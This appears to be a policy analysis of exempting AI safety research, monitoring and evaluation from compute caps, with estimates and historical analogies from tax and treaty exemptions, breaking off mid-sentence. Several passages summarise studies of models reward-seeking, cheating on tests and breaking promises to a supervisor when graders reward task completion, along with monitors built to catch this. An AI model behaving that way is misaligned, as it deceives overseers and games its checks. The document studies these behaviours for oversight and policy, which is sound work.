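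A company with a million H100-equivalents that devotes 3 to 4.4% of them to safety research uses 5 to 7 million GPU-hours a week on it. That is enough for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP every ten to fourteen weeks, or for more than 160,000 flattery experiments every week. No safety team has that many small experiments to run. Most of the compute presumably goes to much larger jobs, such as AI agents that work for days or training at close to production scale, where safety work is also hardest to distinguish from capability work.

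Anthropic warned against reading the 6% as a measure of effort, because safety research usually needs less compute than frontier training. This is plausible, and it strengthens the case for an exemption, because if safety research uses little compute, exempting it would add little to a company's total. But it also means that the percentage doesn't show whether a safety team has all the compute it needs or is badly short of chips.

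### OpenAI's 20%

OpenAI had promised a much larger share three years earlier. In July 2023 it announced a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems smarter than people. The company said it would use a fifth of the compute it had "secured to date" on this problem over four years. Co-founder Ilya Sutskever and researcher Jan Leike led the team.

By May 2024 Sutskever and Leike had both resigned, and OpenAI had disbanded their team of about 25 people. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said it never received anything close to 20%. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra chips in between, but managers routinely turned down the team's requests. Leike wrote after resigning that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Five of the sources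 said the problem got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman and then lost influence in the company. A sixth said the team had been short of compute from the start. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

Whether OpenAI broke its promise depends partly on how the 20% was meant to be calculated. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody ever told the team, and listed several possible interpretations. The table below shows the result for each, using Epoch AI's estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 103,000 H100s in 2023 and 1.7 million in 2025. The 2023 figure only approximates the compute OpenAI had "secured to date", which might also include chips it had ordered but not yet received.

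| Reading of the pledge | H100-equivalents in the first year | Share of OpenAI's 2025 compute |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of the 2023 stock in each of four years | 20,600 | 1.2% |
| 5% of the 2023 stock in each of four years | 5,150 | 0.3% |
| 1 to 2% for three years, the rest in the fourth | 1,030 to 2,060 | about 0.1% |
| 20% of whatever OpenAI has at the time | 20,600 | 20% |

The words "secured to date" rule out the last reading, although many people took it from the headline number. OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold in two years, so whether the percentage applied to a fixed amount of compute or a growing one soon mattered more than the percentage itself. By 2025, the most generous reading that fits the text would have required only 1.2% of the company's compute, less than half the lower estimate for Anthropic.

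It was also unclear who was meant to receive the compute. OpenAI told US senators in 2024 that the commitment had always covered safety efforts across the whole company and that it was still upholding it. The original announcement gives some support for this broad scope because it said many teams would contribute, but it described the goal as aligning superintelligence, not safety in general. If the commitment covers everything a company calls safety, refusal training and misuse filters for the current product can use up much of the compute.

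According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker reported in April 2026 that the team had received about 1 to 2% of compute, on OpenAI's oldest hardware. That is a small fraction of what most readers expected in 2023, but it is consistent with the third reading, under which OpenAI could leave most of the work until the fourth year and would not be in default before July 2027. The age of the hardware also matters, because an hour on an old chip counts as a full GPU-hour unless the rules convert it to H100-equivalents. A company could therefore meet a quota set in unadjusted hours with chips that nobody else wants.

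The episode is better evidence about demand for compute than about compliance. The team asked for chips and did not get them, so it used less than it could have. The same may be true of Anthropic's 6%, in which case an exemption capped at current use would lock in the shortage. However, OpenAI's managers were choosing between safety experiments and capability experiments that needed the same chips. Under a binding cap with an exemption, the company could not give those chips to capability research, so its managers would have less reason to refuse the safety team's requests.

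### Other developers, and the cost of monitoring

No comparable figure from Google DeepMind or Meta appears to be public. Epoch AI explains that even the total compute of their AI teams is uncertain, because their parent companies own the chips and also use them for other things. Financial accounts don't show much about safety compute either. Epoch AI's breakdown of spending at Anthropic and two Chinese developers, Minimax and Z.ai, separates research compute from other compute but has no category for safety.

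Staff numbers are a possible substitute for compute figures. Olson's *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026) roughly estimates that the people working to make AI safe might all fit on one transatlantic flight. But compute per researcher varies too much to work out from a headcount how many chips they need, and AI agents are weakening the connection further. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's researchers run more experiments now that they work with coding agents, and argues that an automated AI researcher could also be an automated alignment researcher. A safety team of 25 with thousands of agents might use more compute than a team of 250 did in 2023.

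OpenAI has given one other figure. In August 2026, after pausing some of its frontier training, it said that new safety monitoring, in which one AI system checks what another is doing, added about 20% to compute use (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). This figure resembles OpenAI's old pledge but measures something else, because monitoring is an ongoing overhead of using agents and produces no research findings.

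Monitoring's share of a company's compute depends on which work is monitored. If OpenAI monitored all its research, and research used half of its compute before monitoring was added, the overhead would be about 9% of the total including monitoring. That is two to three times the estimated share of safety research at Anthropic. If OpenAI monitored only agents that use a tenth of its compute, the overhead would be about 2%.

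The compute a monitor needs also depends on how much it reads. Anthropic's real-time system covered more than a billion agent decisions in August 2026 and blocked about one in 47,000, IT之家 reports. If a model with 100 billion parameters read 10,000 tokens before each decision, a billion checks would take 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, at two FLOP per parameter per token. That is about 1.4 million GPU-hours, or 0.2% of a month's compute at a company with a million H100-equivalents. Reading ten times as much context would raise the share to 2%.

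An exemption that covers safety research but not monitoring could therefore leave out the larger use of compute. Larsen and Dean would log monitoring as a separate type of workload, which would at least show how much compute it uses. If monitoring counted against a cap, every monitored agent would use more of the cap than the same agent unmonitored, giving a company a reason to watch its agents less closely.

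### What it costs to test a model

Published costs of single evaluations are low. CRUX, a Princeton-based evaluation project, asked an agent to build an iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. According to MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), the test cost about $1,000, including $25 for development, which took 45 minutes. An earlier project with some of the same researchers, the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), ran nine models through nine benchmarks in 21,730 attempts for about $40,000, or about $4,400 per model.

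A 10²⁶ FLOP training run takes about 70 million GPU-hours, or $140 million at an assumed $2 each. Testing a model on nine benchmarks would add 0.003% to that cost. The comparison is rough because evaluators pay the customer price for tokens, which includes the developer's profit, while a developer testing its own model pays only for the chips.

Developers run other tests besides benchmarks before a release. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, which describes the model's safety testing, reports a behavioural audit of 3,200 sessions, according to MINT Research (2026). If each session took 100,000 tokens and the model used 100 billion parameters, the audit would use 6.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, only about one and a half times the compute of the flattery experiment.

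Cybersecurity tests use more compute because the agents work for longer. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute gave agents up to 100 million tokens per attempt on a simulated corporate network. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. One 100-million-token attempt takes about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for a model of the same size, so a hundred attempts take about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, as much as the 10,000 shorter break-ins described at the start.

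That result is a reason to expect evaluation to take more compute over time. If a model keeps improving with more tokens, a test that stops at 10 million understates what an attacker who uses more could do. Evaluators then have to run longer tests until the results level off or their budget runs out.

Neither the developers nor the government institutes appear to have published how much compute a complete pre-release testing programme uses, so any total is a guess. A generous guess is 100 tests, each using as much compute as the simulated break-ins. Together they would take 2 × 10²³ FLOP, or 0.2% of a 10²⁶ FLOP training run. Their share of GPU-hours would be larger, because generating text one token at a time leaves a chip's arithmetic units idle most of the time. If the chips ran at a tenth of their training efficiency, the programme would take 1.4 million GPU-hours, or 2% of the training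 run's GPU-hours.

This guess leaves out fine-tuning a copy of the model to bring out its full ability. Fine-tuning as lightly as in the flattery experiment would add almost nothing, but trying to match what a determined developer could achieve with reinforcement learning could use more compute than all the tests together.

Some of this compute would need no exemption. METR, an independent evaluator, says that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access to models and free tokens. Larsen and Dean count a company's own evaluations as internal inference, but an outside evaluator's requests look much like a customer's and could count as external inference, which their cap doesn't limit. METR uses the tokens for research and engineering as well as evaluations. This hardly matters at one small organisation, but a company could give outside partners far more tokens than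 any test requires.

### University machines and public training runs

Most academic groups use too little compute for any compute rule to affect them. Khandelwal and colleagues (2024), in *$100K or 100 Days*, surveyed academic researchers about their chips and then measured what those chips could train. They found that a group with four GPUs could reproduce Pythia-1B, an open language model with a billion parameters, in 18 days. The model was trained on 300 billion tokens, so at the usual estimate of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, the run takes 1.8 × 10²¹ FLOP, slightly less than the simulated break-ins used.

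National research computers are much bigger. Alps, in Switzerland, has more than 10,000 Nvidia GH200 chips, each roughly equal to an H100. The UK's Isambard-AI has about 5,400 of them, and Germany's JUPITER, the European Union's largest machine, has about 24,000. In the United States, the National AI Research Resource began as a pilot in 2024 and gives researchers time on computers that belong to federal agencies and companies, so there is no single machine to compare.

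If each machine did nothing else, JUPITER could finish a 10²⁶ FLOP run in about four months, Alps in nine months and Isambard-AI in about a year and a half. But these machines also simulate climates, proteins and much else, and committees divide their time among many projects. Together, the three have about 40,000 chips, or 2.4% of what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI had in 2025.

The biggest public training runs have come from consortia with unusually large compute allocations. In 2022, an international group of researchers used a French public supercomputer to train BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, on 366 billion tokens. In 2025, two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. The table gives their compute by the usual rule, next to the smaller runs.

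| Training run | FLOP | Fraction of 10²⁶ FLOP | Highest threshold it passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, on four university GPUs | 1.8 × 10²¹ | 1/56,000 | none |
| The 7-billion-parameter university example | 4.2 × 10²² | 1/2,400 | approval under Scher and colleagues' draft (10²²) |
| BLOOM | 3.9 × 10²³ | 1/260 | the Commission's line for general-purpose models (10²³) |
| Apertus | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 1/16 | the ban in Scher and colleagues' draft (10²⁴) |

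Apertus, which universities trained openly with public money, is the important case for anyone drafting an exemption. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would have forbidden it, and a training run about 60% larger would also exceed the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. The largest academic projects have therefore already reached the range where strict per-run thresholds apply, although they remain far below the thresholds in New York and California.

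The same run takes about 4.4 million GPU-hours, which all of OpenAI's 2025 chips together could supply in under three hours. A company-wide budget could therefore have a threshold that covers the leading developers but excludes every university by a wide margin. If it applied only to organisations with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents, for instance, even an institution that owned all three European machines would be exempt.

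### The three categories side by side

The table below shows each category's estimated compute use as a share of the compute of a developer with a million H100-equivalents, or 8.8 billion GPU-hours a year. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic probably had more than a million at the end of 2025. The 6% used to estimate the first row is the only figure that a company measured itself.

| Category | GPU-hours a year | Share of the developer's compute | Basis |
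|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research, strictly defined | 260 to 390 million | 3 to 4.4% | Anthropic's 6%, with research at 50 to 73% of all compute |
| Monitoring of AI agents | 180 to 800 million | 2 to 9% | OpenAI's 20% overhead, applied to a tenth or a half of all compute |
| Evaluation before release | 1.4 to 14 million | 0.02 to 0.2% | 100 large tests per model, one to ten models a year |
| A training run like Apertus | 4.4 million | 0.05% | parameters and tokens |
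| Alps, Isambard-AI and JUPITER, all year | 350 million | 4% | number of chips, with all their time spent on AI |

On these estimates, capping the evaluation exemption at 0.5% of a company's compute would still allow more than twice as much testing as the upper guess. A company would then gain very little by relabelling other work as evaluation. Safety research needs a larger allowance, which makes relabelling a larger risk. The proposed minimum shares of 25% are about six to eight times the share Anthropic appears to use for safety research, so companies would have to find much more safety work to do or stretch the definition.

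The safety row is also the only one based on a single week at a single company. The percentage changes as training runs start and stop, even when the safety teams change nothing. If safety research uses 6 of every 100 research chips and a large training run uses 40, safety's share of research compute rises to 10% when the run ends and the company lends those 40 chips to customers. The week may also have been unusual because Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on July 24, four days after the week ended, and testers are busy in the last days before a release.

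Anthropic is also a poor proxy for the industry, because it chose to publish the figure and a developer with a lower share would have had less reason to. It classified its own work, at a time when no cap gave it a motive to call anything safety research. It expects the numbers to change if companies coordinate on pacing. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes Anthropic's view that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, but that applies more to the number of chips than to how they were used.

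The size of an exemption should depend on how much compute safety teams could use well, but a week of accounts shows only how much they were given. The refused requests at OpenAI suggest that teams can be given much less than they could use, though this evidence comes from one team more than two years ago, before agents could run experiments on their own.

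## What experiments show about exempt work raising capability

In the economic models, the leakage share is an assumption, and raising it from 10% to 50% changes the results a great deal. No experiment appears to have measured it directly. To do so, researchers would have to train one large model with a year of findings from a company's exempt projects and one without them, then compare how much compute each needs to reach the same scores. That would mean paying for the largest training run twice. Researchers have instead measured smaller things, such as how one safety method changed a model's success rate, or how much compute the inventors of the transformer used.

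### Training from human feedback

The best-known case of leakage predates the budget proposals by several years. In 2022 OpenAI applied training from human feedback to GPT-3. People preferred the answers of a feedback-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original with 175 billion. Training the largest version this way took about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, equivalent to about 3,600 GPU-hours on H100s and less than 2% of GPT-3's pre-training compute. OpenAI released ChatGPT, trained with a similar method, later that year.

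It is debatable how much of this gain was capability. The small model followed instructions better than the large one but didn't know more. On several standard language benchmarks, feedback training made the models slightly worse until OpenAI mixed some of the original pre-training text back in. An auditor would have found no leakage by testing knowledge, but a huge amount by asking customers. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, lists human feedback among the post-training techniques that have brought substantial algorithmic progress.

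Training on human feedback shows that a safety method can greatly raise capability. It is a poor guide to the average effect, because people remember it for its success. An estimate of the average would also have to include the safety methods from the same years that did not raise capability.

### Safety benchmarks that track capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether scores on safety benchmarks rise with general capability. They collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They then gave each model a single capability score using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of benchmark scores along which the models differ most. This score captured 71% of the variation across the benchmarks. They compared the models' ranking by capability with their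 ranking on each safety benchmark using the Spearman correlation, which is 100% if two rankings are identical and around zero if they are unrelated.

Two benchmarks of alignment with human preferences tracked capability closely. The correlation was 78.7% for MT-Bench, where a language model grades conversations by criteria meant to match human taste, and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between two anonymous models. The correlations with training compute were nearly the same, at 79.8% and 61.5%. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so MT-Bench is about as good a test of capability as they are. A developer could train a bigger model and present its higher score as progress on alignment, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

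It would be a mistake to put the 78.7% correlation into the leakage formula, because the models differed in size, data and developer all at once, and nobody changed one factor at a time. MT-Bench would correlate with capability even if no alignment researcher had ever improved a model, because bigger models hold better conversations. Conversely, scores on an honesty test might be unrelated to capability even if the team working on honesty had built a better grader that the capability team then used in reinforcement learning. The correlations indicate which scores are bad evidence that a project is safety research, but they don't measure how much capability the project produced.

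The sample is also small. With 26 models, a rank correlation of 62% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 30 to 80%, and the low end is below the 40% that Ren and colleagues treat as a low correlation. The true uncertainty is larger because many of the models belong to the same families. All of them date from mid-2024 or earlier, before developers used much reinforcement learning to teach models to reason. The newer training could have strengthened or weakened the correlation.

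Ren and colleagues recommend that the makers of safety benchmarks report how strongly scores correlate with capability. An auditor could use those correlations to decide what to accept as proof of a safety result. They also cite some methods that made models much more robust without necessarily making them more capable, so exempt safety work doesn't inevitably raise capability.

### Safety research that needs reinforcement learning

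Safety and capability researchers increasingly study the same reinforcement learning runs. A model in such a run may learn to do what its grader rewards instead of what its developer wants, and the two are hard to tell apart when the grader rewards what the developer wants. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to distinguish them. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, took checkpoints (saved intermediate copies) of OpenAI's o3 from a capability-focused run with no safety training.

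The researchers fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other, the preferences were swapped. Both copies then got a coding task that forced them to choose between finishing and keeping a promise to a supervisor. With an earlier checkpoint, the copy taught that the grader rewarded finishing broke the promise 40% of the time, against 24% for the other copy. With a late checkpoint, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points over the run. In tests of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, a version trained to cheat on its tests shifted toward the grader's preference by 86 points on average, against 33 for the unmodified model.

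The o3 run was ordinary capability research, which would count toward a budget whether or not anyone studied it afterwards. The safety work added little compute. The coding comparisons used about 25,000 test attempts for each checkpoint and each pair of conflicting authorities. If the model had 100 billion parameters and each attempt took 10,000 tokens, those attempts would use 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, close to the total for one flattery experiment. Fine-tuning the copies would add to that. For research like this, access to a company's checkpoints matters more than a large compute allowance.

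A capability team could use this result. A model that has learned to please its grader scores well in training and then disappoints customers, so the team would want to know when in a training run this begins and which graders encourage it. Højmark and colleagues set out to measure the tendency, and their measurement does not establish whether acting on it would produce a more capable model. The result may also not carry over to other models. In December, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The replication was a course project, which shows that such work can take little compute when the checkpoints are public.

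*Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (Qu, 2026) comes closer to measuring leakage. Qu used an early checkpoint to build a monitor of a coding model's internal states, then left the monitor unchanged while reinforcement learning made the model cheat more. The monitor still caught the cheating. Qu then used the same representation of the model's internal states to guide training. The guided model cheated less and produced more answers that were both successful and honest than a model trained without guidance.

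A tool that most people would consider safety work made a coding model better at coding. Under Larsen and Dean's strict wording, the work would count as capability research. But part of the gain may only be regained ability. If the unguided model cheated on problems it could have solved, the guidance removed a fault that training had introduced, and a better grader might have done the same.

Other researchers want a general theory of such changes. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It describes numerically which training pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning, and the group checked it against real training pipelines. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) takes up a similar question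 with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. In its simplest form, the equation gives the change in a trait's average level as

change = Cov(w, s) / w̄

where s is the trait score of an answer, w is the factor by which training makes that answer more or less likely, and w̄ is the average of w. (A further term covers changes in the trait itself.) Suppose half of a model's answers flatter the user. The grader ignores flattery, but flattering answers happen to be slightly better in other ways, so training multiplies their probability by 1.2 and leaves the others at 1.0. The covariance is 0.05 and the average of w is 1.1, so one round of training raises flattery by 4.5 percentage points, from 50% to 54.5%, although nobody rewarded it.

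The first experiment in *Trait Hitchhiking* used a table of probabilities instead of a language model. The table covered 512 prompts with 16 possible actions each, and an ordinary laptop could handle its 8,192 entries. Traits that went along with reward became more common, and traits that went against it became less common. The later experiments used small language models, so this kind of work would use very little exempt compute.

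The same equation applies if the trait is a useful habit, such as checking one's own work. A capability team that knew which pressures spread the habit could design its graders to apply them. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, a study without a safety purpose, gives some idea of how useful such knowledge can be. It reports a regularity in how models change during reinforcement learning, which holds across 13 models and 10 training algorithms. Extrapolating the final change from a short early stretch made training up to 2.5 times faster while keeping more than 96% of the reasoning performance. At that rate, a run of 10 million GPU-hours would need only 4 million. A safety team studying how bad traits spread could find something similar by accident.

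Some questions about reinforcement learning will need much larger runs. In the mathematical toy model of *Physics of RL*, training on more diverse tasks makes a model more likely to end up pursuing reward for its own sake. To test that on a real system, a safety team would train one copy on a few kinds of task and another on many. A capability team trying to build a better general-purpose agent would also train it on many kinds of task. Small theoretical studies can raise capability through their findings, but testing this hypothesis at production scale would also produce a stronger model.

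### From test to training

An automatically scored test, such as the simulated break-ins, already has the tasks and the grader that reinforcement learning needs. To train on it, the developer only has to add a step that uses each batch of scores to update the model's parameters.

Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models, as the auditor in a safety test. The auditor questions a target model that has secret instructions to behave oddly, and tries to identify the behaviour. After training, Haiku scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the much larger Opus 4.6. Its realism score rose from 4.6 to 14.0, against 13.1 for Opus, even though the training didn't aim at realism. The skill also carried over to harder targets, which had learned their hidden behaviour through fine-tuning, and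 to different software.

A better auditor is a gain for safety, but the same steps, applied to a test of break-ins or AI research, would train the ability that the evaluators were worried about. Turning a test into training doesn't automatically work, however. Two earlier scoring rules failed because the auditor learned to produce alarming findings or to announce conclusions it had not established. Rosu and Wang got good results only after a judge compared pairs of investigations and the training included targets with nothing to hide. A grader that is good enough to measure a model may be too easy to fool when the model trains against it.

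A developer can also raise capability by fine-tuning a model to imitate the successful attempts logged during an evaluation. The break-in test described at the start produces 10,000 attempts of a million tokens each. If 30% succeed, the logs contain 3 billion tokens of worked examples, including commands and their results. Fine-tuning a model with 100 billion parameters on them takes 1.8 × 10²¹ FLOP, slightly less than the 2 × 10²¹ used by the test. If evaluation were exempt, only the fine-tuning would count toward the company's budget, or about half of the total compute used.

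*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark of how well models choose experiments, shows how easily test logs can be turned into a new dataset. Jaffe and Sherburn took 1,173 experiments from the logs of 120 runs and asked models to predict each result from the experiment's description and earlier results. Recent models have closed about half the gap between a naive guess and the limit set by random noise. They used the dataset only as another test, but a developer could train on similar records, and a model that predicts an experiment's outcome saves the compute needed to run it.

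A company can also gain from a test without training on it, by trying several training recipes and keeping the one that scores best. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) introduces a benchmark in which models choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% agreement among humans. The discussion of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong assumes that developers will use such benchmarks to select recipes, and raises the possibility that the improvement will spread to research judgement in general. It also gives a reason to doubt this, since models would probably already be much stronger if progress on one hard-to-check skill spread easily to others.

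The benchmark's small size also limits this route. With 92 pairs of proposals, a score of 60% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. If a company tried ten equally good recipes and their errors were independent, the highest-scoring one would be about 8 points above average by luck alone. To find real improvements of a few points, the company would need a much larger benchmark, or many benchmarks together.

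### The compute behind earlier advances

A small exemption is safe only if important capability research needs a lot of compute. Barnett tested this on 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models. For each one, Barnett added up the compute used by all the experiments reported in the original paper. The table shows five of the innovations, with GPU-hours calculated for an H100 at the usual 40% efficiency.

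| Innovation | What it does | FLOP | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | splits text into tokens | 9.0 × 10¹⁸ | 6 |
| AdamW | adjusts parameters during training | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 12 |
| Transformer | the basic design of today's language models | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | 28 |
| RMSNorm | keeps the numbers inside a network in a stable range | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 95 |
| FlashAttention | speeds up a central calculation in the transformer | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 430 |

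The transformer experiments used slightly less compute than one flattery experiment. All five innovations together took 8.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 2% of the example university run. A quarter of the 36 innovations needed almost no compute, because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation and could be confirmed without long training runs. Some of these did need many chips at once. ZeRO, which divides a model's memory among chips, used hardware equal to about 50 H100s, fewer than the 64 in the university example.

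Barnett finds that about half of the innovations would have fitted under a cap equal to the training compute of GPT-2, a 2019 model, or under a limit of eight H100s. A strict exemption for universities would therefore have permitted about half of them, and a large company's safety allowance far more. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

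The totals leave out failed and preliminary experiments, which can use more compute than the successful ones. But the conclusion is fairly robust to this omission. Even if the transformer took a hundred times the published compute, that would be 2,800 GPU-hours, a tenth of what the university run used. The sample also includes only published pre-training innovations, and the large companies' secret methods may have needed much more compute.

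These figures show a weakness in the leakage formula, which gives every leaked GPU-hour the same value. A 4% safety allowance at a company with a million H100-equivalents is about 350 million GPU-hours a year, so 28 GPU-hours are far too few to affect the leakage share. Yet the transformer cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 7.2, according to the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. The formula works as an average over many experiments if discoveries come in proportion to the hours spent, but it can be badly wrong about a single project. Barnett's list can't show how likely such a discovery is, because it contains only successes, and nobody knows how many 30-hour experiments produced no such discovery.

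Innovations also increasingly need larger experiments. Among those that needed a significant amount of compute, the requirement grew about 2.5-fold a year. Barnett calculates that if this continues, the median requirement will reach 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1,000 H100s in 2028. A run of that size takes some 700,000 GPU-hours. The university group with 64 chips would need well over a year for it, whereas the company's safety allowance could cover about 500 such projects every year. By then, exempting ordinary university groups would carry little risk of a typical advance, but exempting a company's safety research would carry much more.

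Advances that matter only at scale support the same conclusion. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) recounts AI pioneer Rich Sutton's argument that breakthroughs have mostly come from simple methods that can use ever more compute. Suppose a new method has no advantage at 10²⁰ FLOP, but the amount of compute it is equivalent to doubles, relative to existing methods, with every tenfold increase in scale. Using it would be like having 8 times as much compute at 10²³ FLOP and 64 times as much at 10²⁶ FLOP. A team with 30-hour experiments would discard the method as useless. Even a team that recognised its value would need a run of 10²⁶ FLOP to get the 64-fold gain, and the 70 million GPU-hours for that run would have to come out of the company's capped budget.

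This is the strongest evidence against the fear that small exempt projects could undo a cap, although it weakens as a company's exemption grows. It also doesn't apply to every method. Many of the methods used to build two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, started in small experiments. Barnett notes that only some of the papers included large-scale tests, so others must have tested the rest later, probably with far more compute.

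### More research from the same allowance

A fixed-size exemption also allows more research as AI systems get better at choosing experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn measured this with eight AI research tasks. A model proposes an experiment, a fixed coding agent runs it on a single H100 and reports the results, and the model chooses the next one, until it has used 40 GPU-hours. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same limits, at least two on each task, and models are compared with the best human attempt on each task. A model that needs half as much compute as that expert to reach the same score gets a multiplier of 2.

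The best of the 20 models, Claude Opus 5.5, reached a multiplier of 2.3 (95% range 1.15 to 4.37). An average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary. The leading models' multiplier doubled about every 14 months until December 2025, and has doubled every 3.0 months since then (range 1.7 to 5.0).

If the work done per GPU-hour doubled every three months for a year, one exempt GPU-hour would do as much as 16 do today. This forecast is very rough, with a range from about 5 to more than 130. At the central estimate of 16, a regulator would have to cut an exemption from 10% of a company's compute to about 0.6% within a year to keep the amount of exempt research constant, even if the company bought no new chips.

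However, better research judgement helps the capped research just as much. In the leakage formula, it makes both the budget and the exempt compute 16 times as productive, so an exemption that added a third to a company's effective allowance would still add a third. Better judgement is therefore mainly a problem for the cap itself. Among exemptions, it matters more for those defined by a fixed amount of compute, such as a size limit for small organisations.

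Safety research should benefit too. The TasteVal tasks include predicting human preferences and making models resist adversarial prompts, as well as selecting pre-training data. If the same skill helps with all of them, a safety team can do more with each GPU-hour and could reach a given result with a smaller exemption.

The gain is probably less than 16-fold. Models' final scores, regardless of how quickly they reach them, have doubled only every 14.6 months without accelerating, which would give a factor of 1.8 in a year. A multiplier of 2 means finishing in half the time on the same chip, but a company running thousands of experiments in parallel may not save half its chips. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, which is closer to real research, the multipliers of the two models they tested fell by about half. With so few tasks, the drop was not statistically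 significant.

Part of the saving also comes from compute that TasteVal doesn't count. A model can think for any length of time between experiments, within a total limit of 120 hours. Forcing Opus 5.0 to think more raised the total cost by 53% and its efficiency by an estimated 38%, with a range from a slight loss to more than double. In a company-wide budget, that thinking is internal inference. If an exemption covered a safety team's agents but limited only its experiments, the limit would miss a growing share of the work.

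The models have so far made progress mostly by tuning and combining known methods. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the submitted solutions and about 1,600 further experiments from the best runs, and it found no components new to the literature. The human experts' submissions contained none either. On this evidence, AI agents working under an exemption would find many modest improvements, which a company can still add together, but inventions on the scale of the transformer would remain rare.

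## How research exemptions worked in taxation, whaling and chemical controls

No company has yet had a compute exemption that it could misuse, but governments have favoured or exempted research in other fields for decades. China taxed firms at a lower rate if they reported enough research, and the UK pays part of companies' research costs. The international whaling convention lets governments authorise whaling for science, and two chemical treaties let laboratories use otherwise prohibited substances. In each case, someone could benefit from labelling other activities as research. Tax records can be used to estimate how much relabelling took place.

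### Chinese firms at the tax threshold

China's InnoCom programme taxed the profits of approved high-tech firms at 15%. The ordinary rate for domestic firms was 33% until a reform in 2008, and 25% afterwards. To qualify, a firm had to spend a minimum share of its revenue on research and development. Before the reform, the minimum was 5% for all firms. Afterwards, it was 6% for firms with sales below 50 million yuan, 4% for those with sales up to 200 million, and 3% for larger ones. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, studied how firms responded, using tax records of about 300,000 manufacturers a year from 2008 to 2011.

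The incentive is strongest just below the threshold. Suppose a firm with sales of 1 billion yuan and a profit of 100 million spends 2.9% of its sales on research. It pays 25 million yuan in tax. If it reports another 1 million yuan of existing costs as research, it reaches 3% and its tax falls to 15 million.

In 2011, small firms clustered just above 6%, medium-sized firms just above 4% and large firms just above 3%, and no group clustered at another group's threshold. Large foreign-owned firms, which had low tax rates anyway until 2008, showed no cluster before the reform and a clear one at 3% after it. Chen and colleagues estimated how firms would have been distributed without the programme by fitting a smooth curve to those too far from the threshold to respond. They estimated from this comparison that the programme raised reported research in 2011 by about 25% among large firms near the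 threshold, 17% among medium-sized ones and 10% among small ones.

These increases include both real research and other spending relabelled as research. To separate the two, Chen and colleagues used the fact that Chinese accounting lists research under administrative expenses, together with office salaries, travel and equipment. A firm's other administrative costs should stay about the same if it does more research, but fall if it relabels office salaries as research. Among large firms, these other costs dropped abruptly at the 3% threshold, by 0.8% of sales, or about a quarter of the research the programme required. Small and medium-sized firms showed drops of 1.4% and 1.3% at their own thresholds. They found no such drops at thresholds that didn't apply to the firms, and no sign that firms had manipulated their sales or other types of expense. Inventing costs would have been harder than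 relabelling them, because the tax authority also had invoices from each firm's suppliers and customers.

The drop alone doesn't prove relabelling. A firm might have cut its office costs to pay for research, or started to count research that it had previously overlooked. Firms also choose whether to apply, so those just above a threshold may differ from those just below it. Chen and colleagues therefore built a model in which each firm decides how much real research to add and how much to relabel, and fitted it to the data for large firms. The expected cost of relabelling, per yuan of reported research, is

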